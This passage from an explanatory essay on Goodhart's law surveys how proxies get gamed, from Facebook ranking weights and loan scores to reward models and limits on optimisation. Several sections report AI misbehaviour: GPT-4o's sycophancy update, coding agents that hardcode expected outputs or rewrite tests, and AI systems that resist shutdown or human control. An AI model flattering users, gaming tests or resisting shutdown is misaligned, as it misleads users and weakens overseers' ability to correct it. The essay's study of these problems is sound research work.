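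Publishers and political parties adapted to the points. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. This is the party's own account, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India. Traffic to some publishers also fell in the first half of 2018, by 13% at BuzzFeed and 46% at Breitbart. Those figures are weaker evidence about the ranking. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) points out that isolating the effect of a ranking change requires controlling for how much news publishers post and how users engage with other content.

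By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Merrill and Oremus report how the weights changed:

| Date | Value of a reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 for every emoji |
| 2018 | 4 for every emoji |
| 2020 | 1.5 for every emoji |
| September 2020 | 0 for "angry", 2 for "love" and "sad" |

Employees had proposed cutting the value of angry reactions in 2019, but the company was reluctant to treat emotions differently. Angry reactions mattered because they were concentrated on particular posts, so platform-wide totals would not have made the problem obvious. In one week there were about 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three sources.

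After Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active. Facebook could therefore reduce this harm without losing engagement. The case is partly one of a correlated proxy, because the company valued angry reactions only as a sign of engagement.

Other corrections did seem to involve a tradeoff. In early tests, false content spread less when Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts that people were likely to spread through chains of reshares. In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the same metric the change was meant to correct.

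A separate safeguard, which let Facebook demote a harmful post by halving its score, failed for the highest-scoring posts. Halving worked for an average post, which scored a few hundred. But scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion, so a post could still be at the top of the feed after its score was halved.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Weights can also shift without anyone intending it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

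OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update that made its model more sycophantic combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

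For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a candid one on the primary signal, and each of three additions favours flattery by 0.4 points. The candid answer still leads by 0.6 points with one addition and by 0.2 with two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Each addition would look harmless if tested separately, because the reversal appears only when all three are combined.

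The tests before release also had a gap, because no evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update. The comparison test wasn't an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that the new reward had encouraged.

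By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

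OpenAI called its later, more detailed diagnosis an early assessment. It didn't publish the weights or a test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The company also said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its evaluations before release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. This veto works like a minimum in constrained RLHF, because a high score elsewhere can't make up for a failure. It also gives weight to the judgement of expert testers, who had noticed something that the measurements did not show.

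## How strongly a score should respond to features that can be gamed

Facebook's ranking system once gave an angry reaction as many points as five likes. Those points are a score response, which is how much a score or reward changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. In a weighted sum, it is the feature's weight. Sensitivity, by contrast, is the true utility gained per unit of resource. Facebook could cut the score response to anger from 5 to 0 without changing what an angry reaction was worth to anyone.

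Designers often choose the feature weights that best predict value in past data. This works badly if people can easily raise a feature without adding value.

### A loan score with two features

Suppose a lender estimates applicants' reliability from the number of text messages they send, m, and their record of paying rent, r. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average, and they are uncorrelated. In past data, reliability is exactly 3m + r, but sending more messages doesn't make anyone more reliable.

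After the lender announces the score, half the applicants change nothing. The other half raise m by 2 for each point of weight it has in the score. Nobody can change r. With a weight of 3, the gamers raise m by 6 and their scores by 18. The lender notices that the average score has risen by 9 and subtracts 9 from every score, which leaves the gamers overrated by 9 and everyone else underrated by 9.

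A lower weight reduces this damage but loses information. If the weight on messages is w, the typical error (the root mean square) is √(w⁴ + (3 − w)²).

| Weight on messages | Error from gaming | Error from lost information | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The best weight for messages is 1, although they were three times as predictive as rent in the past data. Ignoring messages is much better than keeping their original weight, but giving them a little weight is better still. An extra message adds nothing to reliability, so its sensitivity is 0. The best weight therefore matches neither the feature's past predictive power nor its sensitivity.

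The errors arise because some applicants game more than others. If every applicant raised m by the same amount, the lender could subtract the same number from every score and lose no accuracy, although the applicants would still have wasted their effort. If reliable applicants were better at gaming, a gamed feature could become more informative.

Many organisations retrain their scores on recent data instead of anticipating gaming. In this example, retraining on data gathered under a weight of w gives a new weight of 3/(1 + w²). Starting from 3, the lender would move to 0.3, then to 2.75, and eventually alternate between about 2.62 and 0.38. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports the same kind of alternation in a simulation with three features, where it had not settled after 1,000 rounds.

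Retraining would leave a weight of about 1.21 unchanged, but that weight is still slightly too high and gives an error of 2.31. When the lender uses the best weight, 1, refitting to the latest data would always raise it to 1.5, so the lender has to commit to ignoring those data. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik recommend this kind of commitment in general, with the designer putting less weight on manipulable data than the data seem to justify. A search engine or a government can make such a commitment, but in lending, they say, competition may push the market back to the weights that fit the latest data.

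Ordinary statistical methods for keeping weights small only partly help. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows that if the cost of manipulating a feature rises with the square of the change, the resulting bias is proportional to the penalty that ridge regression puts on large weights. But standard penalties don't depend on how easy each feature is to game. In another of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, a common method called LASSO first dropped the feature that was hard to manipulate, because it was the weaker predictor in the original data.

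### Paying for effort

The lender only wants to predict reliability, but an employer who ties pay to a score wants to change what people do. The employer's best weights therefore depend on the effort those weights encourage.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks. It explains why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

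Suppose a worker will work eight hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the hours are divided between making parts and checking them. The employer can count parts but can't observe checking. If the value of the day's work is the hours spent making multiplied by the hours spent checking, the best division is four hours of each, for a value of 16. The worker will divide the day this way if asked. But any bonus per part, however small, makes the worker prefer making to checking. The worker then stops checking, and the value of the work falls to zero. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the count of parts is perfectly accurate.

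Usually a bonus draws only some effort away from the unmeasured task. In the simplest version of the model, where the worker is indifferent to risk, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

B₁ − q × B₂

Here B₁ is what another unit of measured effort is worth to the employer, B₂ is the same for unmeasured effort, and q is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The formula sets the bonus equal to the employer's net gain from another unit of measured effort. If B₁ is 5, B₂ is 6 and q is 0.5, the best bonus is 2. If B₂ is 10 instead, the best bonus is zero. If effort on one task makes the other easier, q is negative and the bonus should exceed 5.

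*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in Chinese factories. Managers observed only the quantity that workers produced, so the researchers hired inspectors to check quality in secret. They then introduced a bonus for quantity. Some workers had a flat base wage, while others already earned a piece rate (a payment for each item). The data cover 126 workers and more than 2,200 observations.

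In Hong and colleagues' 2013 working paper, the bonus greatly increased quantity and sharply reduced quality among workers on a flat wage. Among those on a piece rate, it slightly increased quantity and had no effect on quality. The published version more cautiously reports that workers traded quality for quantity, but that the effect was statistically significant only under the flat wage.

The difference fits the theory, because workers on a piece rate already had a reason to favour quantity and the bonus added less incentive for them. But the difference doesn't show that piece rates protect quality, because these workers may have cut back on quality long before the inspectors arrived.

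### When a score can make honest effort pay

Sometimes a designer can measure several features, each of which people can raise honestly or by gaming. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a scoring rule can induce the kind of effort the designer wants.

Suppose a student's grade depends on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour spent preparing to cheat on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour spent copying homework adds 3 points to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating on it earns more per hour than studying. If both count equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points and either kind of cheating earns 3. Studying is the best choice as long as neither weight is more than twice the other.

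Now suppose cheating is easier and adds 5 points an hour. Half an hour of cheating on each feature adds 2.5 points to the test and 2.5 to the homework, more than an hour of studying adds to either. No positive weights can then make studying the better choice, because the student can always improve both features by spending the study time cheating instead.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that such conversions are the general obstacle, and prove that if some reasonable rule can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. A designer who can't find suitable weights therefore won't solve the problem with a more complicated formula. The remaining options are to make gaming harder or to measure something else.

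Some models of strategic classification assume that people always try to raise their scores and know how the scoring works. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends these models to decisions with a pass mark, where people aim only for a good chance of passing, and to people who don't fully understand the rule or how their efforts affect their features.

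### Setting weights by the cost of gaming in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested the lender's approach on 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where 27% of adults had an outstanding loan from a digital credit app at the time. These apps decide whom to lend to based partly on how people use their phones. In one reported case, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

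Financial regulations prevented Björkegren and colleagues from making loans. Instead, their app paid people according to whether their phone use suggested a characteristic such as high income. The experiment had four steps:

1. The app recorded ordinary phone use for some weeks, and a survey supplied participants' actual characteristics.
2. In other weeks, the app offered randomly chosen payments for changing a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The size of people's responses revealed how costly each behaviour was to manipulate.
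3. Björkegren and colleagues calculated two rules for each characteristic, with at most three features each. The ordinary rule fitted normal behaviour. The robust rule fitted the behaviour they expected once people knew the weights.
4. They assigned the rules at random. Some participants saw the formula and could try it out in a calculator, while others learned only what the app was trying to guess.

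The number of texts people sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th.

The table shows the rules for income. Weights are in cents per action, and a higher cost means the behaviour is harder to manipulate.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Ordinary weight | Robust weight |
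|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the weight on sent texts by nearly three quarters, and replaced received texts with evening texts, which are slightly harder to manipulate.

Across all the characteristics, the typical errors in payment were as follows.

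| Condition | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected without gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Showing people the ordinary rule's formula raised its error by 23%. Showing them the robust rule's formula instead produced an error only 9.3% higher than that of the ordinary rule when its formula was hidden. The robust rule would have been slightly worse than the ordinary one if nobody had gamed it, so its advantage came from accounting for manipulation.

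The evidence is unusually direct because Björkegren and colleagues put the rules into use and paid real money. But both rules predicted poorly. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage when participants were shown the formula was $0.19, too small to distinguish from chance in that sample.

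The model of gaming was also only partly right. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the ordinary rule with its formula shown, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rule was much closer to the actual error. The robust rule's weights were therefore useful even though the model greatly overestimated the damage they were meant to prevent.

Measuring the costs of manipulation took months of paid trials, and Björkegren and colleagues could afford to test only some of the behaviours the app recorded. In a 2026 appendix, they tried replacing the trials with hypothetical survey questions. For the behaviours in these rules, the survey implied costs between about 3.8 and 5.9, while the measured costs ranged from 0.035 to 3.5. The model predicted that the survey-based rule for income would still achieve about four fifths of the improvement available with measured costs,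 but that the one for intelligence would achieve none. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), had better results from asking 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond. Their guesses implied costs that were too low overall but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones.

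Setting weights by how hard each feature is to game doesn't account for behaviour that changes the outcome itself. A student who studies to raise a test score also learns more, so a rule that treated every score increase as manipulation would put too little weight on the test. The method therefore suits a lender better than a school.

### Secrecy, randomisation and diversification

Designers can also make a score harder to game without changing its average weights. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) reviews several ways to do this and the drawbacks of each.

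Keeping the formula secret worked well in Kenya, at least for a few weeks. When participants saw the formula, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded. When they knew only what the app was trying to guess, fewer than 39% were. For example, people told to use their phones like high earners tended to make fewer calls, although high earners make more.

Manheim warns that secrecy becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded, and that managers may leak the details if the results reflect on them. Secrecy works best for a measure that designers use once and then replace, such as an exam with new questions every year. A secret rule is also hard to reconcile with demands that people should know how a decision about them was made. Using the robust rule can limit the damage from disclosure, since it was no less accurate than the ordinary rule while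 hidden and lost less accuracy when disclosed.

Randomisation makes the reward for gaming uncertain, but it doesn't always improve the score. Suppose the lender gives messages a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and applicants respond to the average weight of 1. The typical error is then about 2.65, compared with 2.24 for a fixed weight of 1, because the lender ignores the information in messages half the time and rewards gaming too much the rest of the time.

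In the student example, where cheating adds 3 points an hour, randomisation does help. If the teacher tosses a coin at the end of term to decide whether to grade the test or the homework, an hour of studying earns 2 points for certain, while an hour of cheating earns 3 points half the time. A student who wants the highest average grade will study, and the teacher has to grade only one of the two. Manheim notes that people may see such a lottery as unfair.

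Diversification means using several measures together. The homework grade made studying worthwhile because cheating on the test didn't raise it. Manheim points out that a school that measures only reading and arithmetic gives science, art and physical education a weight of zero, so even a crude measure of those subjects can be valuable. But a longer formula may motivate people less because it is harder to understand, and its designers will find it harder to predict how people will game it. If people can game each measure separately with little effort, as when cheating added 5 points an hour, combining them doesn't help.

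Designers can also choose some of the weights after people have acted, which lets them discount a measure that someone has gamed. This delays feedback and lets whoever sets the weights show favouritism. Human judgement is another option, since colleagues can recognise sloppy work that meets every numerical target, but people can game it by flattering their judges.

### Reward models that respond to style

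Training language models on human judgements creates the same opportunity for gaming. Wang and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for surface traits, such as length and deferential formatting, that still affect a reward model's single score. A language model can produce these traits more easily than it can improve its reasoning, so training favours them. Using an AI judge replaces human biases with those of the AI system.

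To measure how a reward model responds to style, developers need pairs of answers that differ only in style. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so comparing the average scores of long and short answers doesn't isolate the effect of length. To measure the effect of list formatting, developers can rewrite each answer as a list with the same content, score both versions, and average the differences. Someone has to check the rewrites, since they might drop a fact or correct a mistake.

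Suppose a reward model scores an answer 2.0 as plain text and 2.6 as a list, while adding a missing step to the plain text raises its score to 2.3. The language model then gains twice as much reward from changing the format as from completing the answer. In the standard statistical model for comparisons, a score difference of d corresponds to a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e^−d) that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. For the list and the original plain text, d is 0.6, so the predicted probability that people prefer the list is about 65%.

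Developers can use similar pairs to retrain the reward model. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to list the qualities that should decide how good an answer is, such as accuracy and relevance. They then create pairs that differ in one of these qualities and train the reward model to prefer the better answer. Other pairs differ mainly in style and are labelled as ties, which trains the reward model to score both answers equally. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, improved by up to 5.4%, and accuracy in one category improved by up to 13.2%. The reward model was also better at picking the best answer from a larger set of candidates, where gaming is usually a bigger problem.

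This method requires a list of the qualities that matter, but not a list of the style features to ignore, which designers are unlikely to have. If accuracy were missing from the list of qualities, these pairs would not train the reward model to respond more to accuracy.

Ignoring style completely isn't always best either. If a reward model can judge the content of an answer directly, style adds no information. But if it can't follow a long proof, careful presentation may be weak evidence of careful work. The lender's calculation then applies, and the best response to style may be small but not zero.

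Developers can exploit an AI judge's bias toward certain styles without training anything, sometimes by accident. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that automatically revised its own instructions to satisfy an AI judge. After one revision adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at its task of identifying defects.

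Instructions of this kind are easier to inspect than a network's weights, and developers can restore an earlier version. But Wahi warns that changing one line can greatly alter behaviour, so reading the instructions doesn't replace an independent test of the task. He also notes that a judge's error is harmless if it raises every answer's score by the same amount, just as gaming was harmless when every applicant did it equally. Favouring style is harmful because it raises some answers above better ones.

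### Agents that pass tests without doing the task

Scores based on programming tests can be gamed, even though they seem more objective because code either passes a test or fails it. A test suite checks only some of a program's requirements, so an AI agent can write code that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs and fails on all others. The agent can also rewrite the tests.

These shortcuts resemble the student's easier form of cheating, so changing the weights on the visible tests doesn't help. Developers need a feature that the shortcut doesn't raise, such as performance on hidden tests with new inputs. Hidden tests rely on secrecy, and they stop working if the agent can find or edit them.

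## Limiting optimisation and stopping when true utility falls

Designers who can't make a score hard to game can still limit how far they optimise it. Neth proposes a simple way of doing this, which he calls "chill optimization":

1. Build the best proxy available and optimise it.
2. Stop when true utility starts to fall.
3. Look for a better proxy and repeat.

This takes much less knowledge than the exchange rule, because people only have to tell whether things are getting better or worse overall.

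If the recommender system's designers maximised A + B along the path in the earlier table and checked true utility at each state, they would see it dip at (6, 6, 4, 3.46) and stop there. True utility would still be 1.46 points higher than at the start.

Neth doesn't claim that the procedure reaches the best state, or even that it improves on the starting state, because true utility may fall immediately, as it would if the optimiser began by trading diversity for engagement quality. The rule also stops at the first dip, even if true utility would later have recovered and risen higher.

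Delays make the rule less safe. If the designers learned each state's true utility one step late, they would notice the dip only at (7, 7, 1, 1), where true utility is 16, already below its starting value. They might also be unable to go back. Wolf and colleagues' language models did not recover when training continued from an overoptimised version.

True utility can also fall for other reasons, such as a natural disaster or the actions of an adversary. Stopping would then abandon a proxy that was helping. A platform could partly separate these causes by leaving some randomly chosen users on the old ranking and comparing them with the rest, but this would miss any harm that spreads to both groups.

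Finally, someone has to be able and willing to stop the optimisation. Neth notes that institutions may have legal or organisational reasons to continue. Facebook, for example, was reluctant to give up its "meaningful social interactions" metric. An AI system might also resist being switched off. Neth cites some evidence of this in language models, though he thinks it is unclear how much is role-play. He argues that getting AI systems to accept being switched off is still easier than constructing the best proxy for every state.

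Maier, Maier and David (2025) are less optimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that strong optimisation favours resisting human control, because that control rules out some of the highest-scoring actions. They also argue that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation will start to fail, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation instead of a plan to react to harm. But choosing a sensible limit requires some idea of where true utility might start to fall.

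### Predicting the turn from an angle

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for stopping optimisation before true reward can fall. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it.

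If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90°, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both the proxy and the true reward. When the path hits a face of the solid, it must turn and slide along that face. True reward may then keep rising or start to fall. The path turns again at each new face, and after each turn the proxy rises less per unit of distance.

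The rule uses this slowdown as a warning. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, the designers should stop as soon as

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × L

where L is the proxy gain per unit of distance when moving straight in the proxy's direction.

For example, if θ is 30° and L is 1 for both rewards, the threshold is 0.5. Along a face at 50° to the proxy's direction, the proxy gains about 0.64 per unit of distance. The true reward's direction is at most 80° from this path, so true reward rises by at least 0.17 per unit and the designers can continue. If the next face is at 70°, the proxy gains only 0.34 per unit and they should stop. The true reward's direction could be 100° from this path, in which case true reward would fall by 0.17 per unit. But it could also be only 40° away, in which case true reward would rise by 0.77 per unit and stopping would miss a large gain.

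If the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps falling, no other point on the path has a better worst case. Karwowski and colleagues also give an objective for finding the policy with the best worst case among all policies. Like Liu and colleagues' max-min method, it rewards movement in the proxy's direction and penalises movement at right angles to it.

They tested the stopping rule in small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated worlds. For each true reward, they created ten proxies at increasing distances from it. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented the fall in all of them.

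Stopping early lost an average of about 10% of true reward in the random worlds, where the median loss was only about 0.1%, and 44% in the cliff environments. In about four fifths of the experiments, there would have been no fall to prevent. In the rest, the fitted trend suggests that stopping early was better on average than continuing only when the fall exceeded about a fifth of the range between the worst and best possible true reward.

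The test also favoured the rule, because Karwowski and colleagues had both reward functions and could calculate the angle. Designers would have to estimate it, perhaps by asking experts to score a sample of behaviour. They would lose the guarantee if their estimate were too low and stop too soon if it were too high.

### The rise and fall of true reward in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, provided the measurements on which many later experiments with language models build. They used the set-up that Coste and colleagues later adopted, with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The change in gold score approximately followed these formulas:

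- Choosing the best of n answers: d × (α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

The constant α measures how quickly the score rises at first, and β how quickly the gains disappear. Both depend on the reward model and the method, and Gao and colleagues estimated them from the results. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 (about 1,400 answers) and returns to 0 when d is 5. The score declined less with larger reward models and more training data.

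These formulas describe what happened to particular models, so designers can't use them to decide when to stop optimising a new one. Later work also showed that the fall in true utility can be avoided, for instance by using Coste and colleagues' cautious ensembles in best-of-n selection.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) looked for a mathematical reason for the single peak. They consider methods that steadily shift probability towards a model's answers with higher proxy scores as optimisation increases. According to their theorem, expected true reward then changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

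They state this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but that is too general. Suppose the lower half of answers by proxy score are poor and worth 0, the next 40% are good and worth 1, and the top 10% are padded and worth 0. Expected true reward then has a single peak. But if the top 1% are instead good and worth 1, it rises, falls and then rises again.

| Answers sampled | True reward if the whole top 10% is bad | True reward if the top 1% is good |
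|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 300 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

For best-of-n selection, the conclusion does hold if the true reward of individual answers switches between rising and falling at most once as their proxy rank rises. This is plausible for a reward model that is reliable except on the answers it ranks highest, but designers would have to check it.

Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem to choose how hard to optimise. Their method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to solve for the setting at which further optimisation stops helping. In the right-hand column, the curve of expected true reward is also flat at its lowest point, near 25 answers, so the designers should plot the whole curve before trusting the solution.

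HedgeTune also works with a softer selection method, which samples n answers and picks one at random, favouring higher scores. At the best setting, the covariance between proxy rank and true reward among the selected answers is zero. The designers can favour high scores more strongly as long as higher-ranked answers in this group still tend to be better, but they have gone too far once those answers tend to be worse.

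Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made true reward fall as the proxy rose among the highest-scoring answers. Even when this affected only the top 5%, a well-chosen soft method earned about 10% more true reward than always taking the highest score, once there were about 50 answers to choose from. They also trained small reward models on a larger model's preferences. Tuning kept true reward at its peak in cases where it rose and then fell, and the best setting ignored the proxy when it was misleading from the start.

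These results partly counter Maier and colleagues' claim that nobody can find the point of failure in advance. When the optimiser only selects among answers that the original model already writes, a sample of true scores can be used to find that point. But training can produce answers that the original model would almost never write, and a sample from that model would provide little information about them.

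### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a limit on optimisation that doesn't require finding where true utility peaks. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of options, such as plans that people might propose. It keeps the fraction q of options with the highest proxy scores and picks one of them at random.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans. One exploits a flaw in the proxy, so it has the highest score, but it would do 1,000 units of harm. The others are harmless.

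| Method of choice | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Highest proxy score | Certain | 1,000 |

A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so it can't raise expected harm by more than that factor. The designers don't need to know which plans are harmful or why, as long as the trusted distribution rarely produces serious harm. They also have to accept that a quantilizer will usually miss the best plan.

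The limit also weakens if the system quantilizes each step separately. Over ten steps with q at 10%, a harmful sequence of actions could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. Quantilizing over complete plans avoids this, but requires a way to generate and score them.

### Why rare, large errors matter

A quantilizer limits harm, but whether the top 1% of options are better than the top 10% depends on the proxy's errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the proxy as the true goal plus an error, and show that the effect of strong selection depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger (the error's tail).

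Suppose half of all options are good, with a value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. Each option's proxy score is its value plus an independent error. To score above a threshold t, a good option needs an error above t − 1, and a bad one needs an error above t. The table shows the share of options scoring above t that are good. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and the power-law errors are at least 1 and exceed any larger x with probability 1/x³.

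| Threshold | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 73% | 54% |

With normal errors, an error of 5 is over a hundred times rarer than an error of 4, so a very high score is strong evidence that an option is good. With power-law errors, an error of 20 is nearly as common as one of 19, so being good makes little difference to an option's chance of passing, and the share of good options falls back towards the original 50%. Exponential errors fall in between, because each extra point reduces the chance by the same factor.

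El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, stronger selection eventually stops helping but does no harm. With power-law errors, the average goal rises, then falls back towards what it would have been without selection. For the power-law case, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

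where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal before selection. If ρ is 0.9, designers should take no fewer than about the top 48%. If ρ is 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

This rule of thumb is too strict for some goals. If the goal also follows a power law, a few options are vastly better than the rest, and high scores are more likely to be deserved. In one such example, the formula gave a stopping point of one in 256, but harm began only when selection reached about one in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation among top options approaches 1, and strong selection works well.

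### Tails and KL penalties

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends these results to a broader range of distributions and shows that heavy tails can also make the KL penalty in RLHF ineffective. A policy can behave almost exactly like the original model but still, very occasionally, produce an output with an enormous score.

Suppose the original model's chance of exceeding a score of t is 1/t³, and a new policy raises that chance to 1/t. This adds roughly 1 to the average score, whatever the value of t. The KL divergence is about 0.013 nats when t is 1,000 and about 0.00003 when t is a million. The policy can therefore earn a higher score with almost no KL divergence from the original model, but true utility doesn't improve if the high scores come from errors. Kwa and colleagues note that training won't necessarily find such policies. A reward with an upper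 limit rules them out.

To see how realistic this is, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to random text and to ordinary output from a language model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one set was ambiguous. They also searched for text with very high scores. Making a language model output the best text they found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

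Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, in which case theory predicts that true utility will keep rising under optimisation. But experiments with similar reward models have repeatedly found that it falls. The theory probably fails here because it assumes that errors are independent of true utility, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. For example, padding an answer can raise its score while making it worse.

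Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the proxy's error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting harder on the proxy keeps raising the goal, even when goal and error are correlated. The correlation between proxy and goal among the top options still falls towards zero, so a vanishing correlation is not enough to show that optimisation has become harmful.

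In their other example, lighter tails lead to worse outcomes, contrary to the usual advice. Large errors occur mainly when the goal is low. As the threshold m rises, the average goal shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹, where a larger b means a lighter tail. Raising the threshold tenfold divides the average goal by about 100 when b is 3, and by about 1,000 when b is 4. Designers therefore need to know which options have the large errors, as well as how large the errors are.

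El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommender system shows how such a link can arise. Users' preferences drift towards what they have already seen, and the designers underestimate this effect when they predict satisfaction. Across 100,000 algorithms, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The best algorithm achieved an actual satisfaction of 56,539, but the one with the highest predicted satisfaction achieved 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present this simple model as strong evidence about real platforms. But testing an algorithm on past data would miss the same effect, because the algorithm changes users' preferences only after release.

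### How much information a safe objective needs

Designers might hope to avoid limits by making the proxy detailed enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, calculates how much detail they would need if they had to fix the objective before the agent learned about its environment. The agent then finds the policy that maximises the proxy. For true reward to stay above a safety threshold V on average, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

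(1/p) × D(V, v)

Here p is the highest probability, among all outcomes, with which a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, where each outcome's probability is averaged over possible environments. v is the average true reward from maximising an objective unrelated to what people want, plus half a standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability v.

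D reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome. But that outcome may be impossible, so the objective has to identify enough alternatives for at least one to be attainable. If each has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the agent needs about a million of them.

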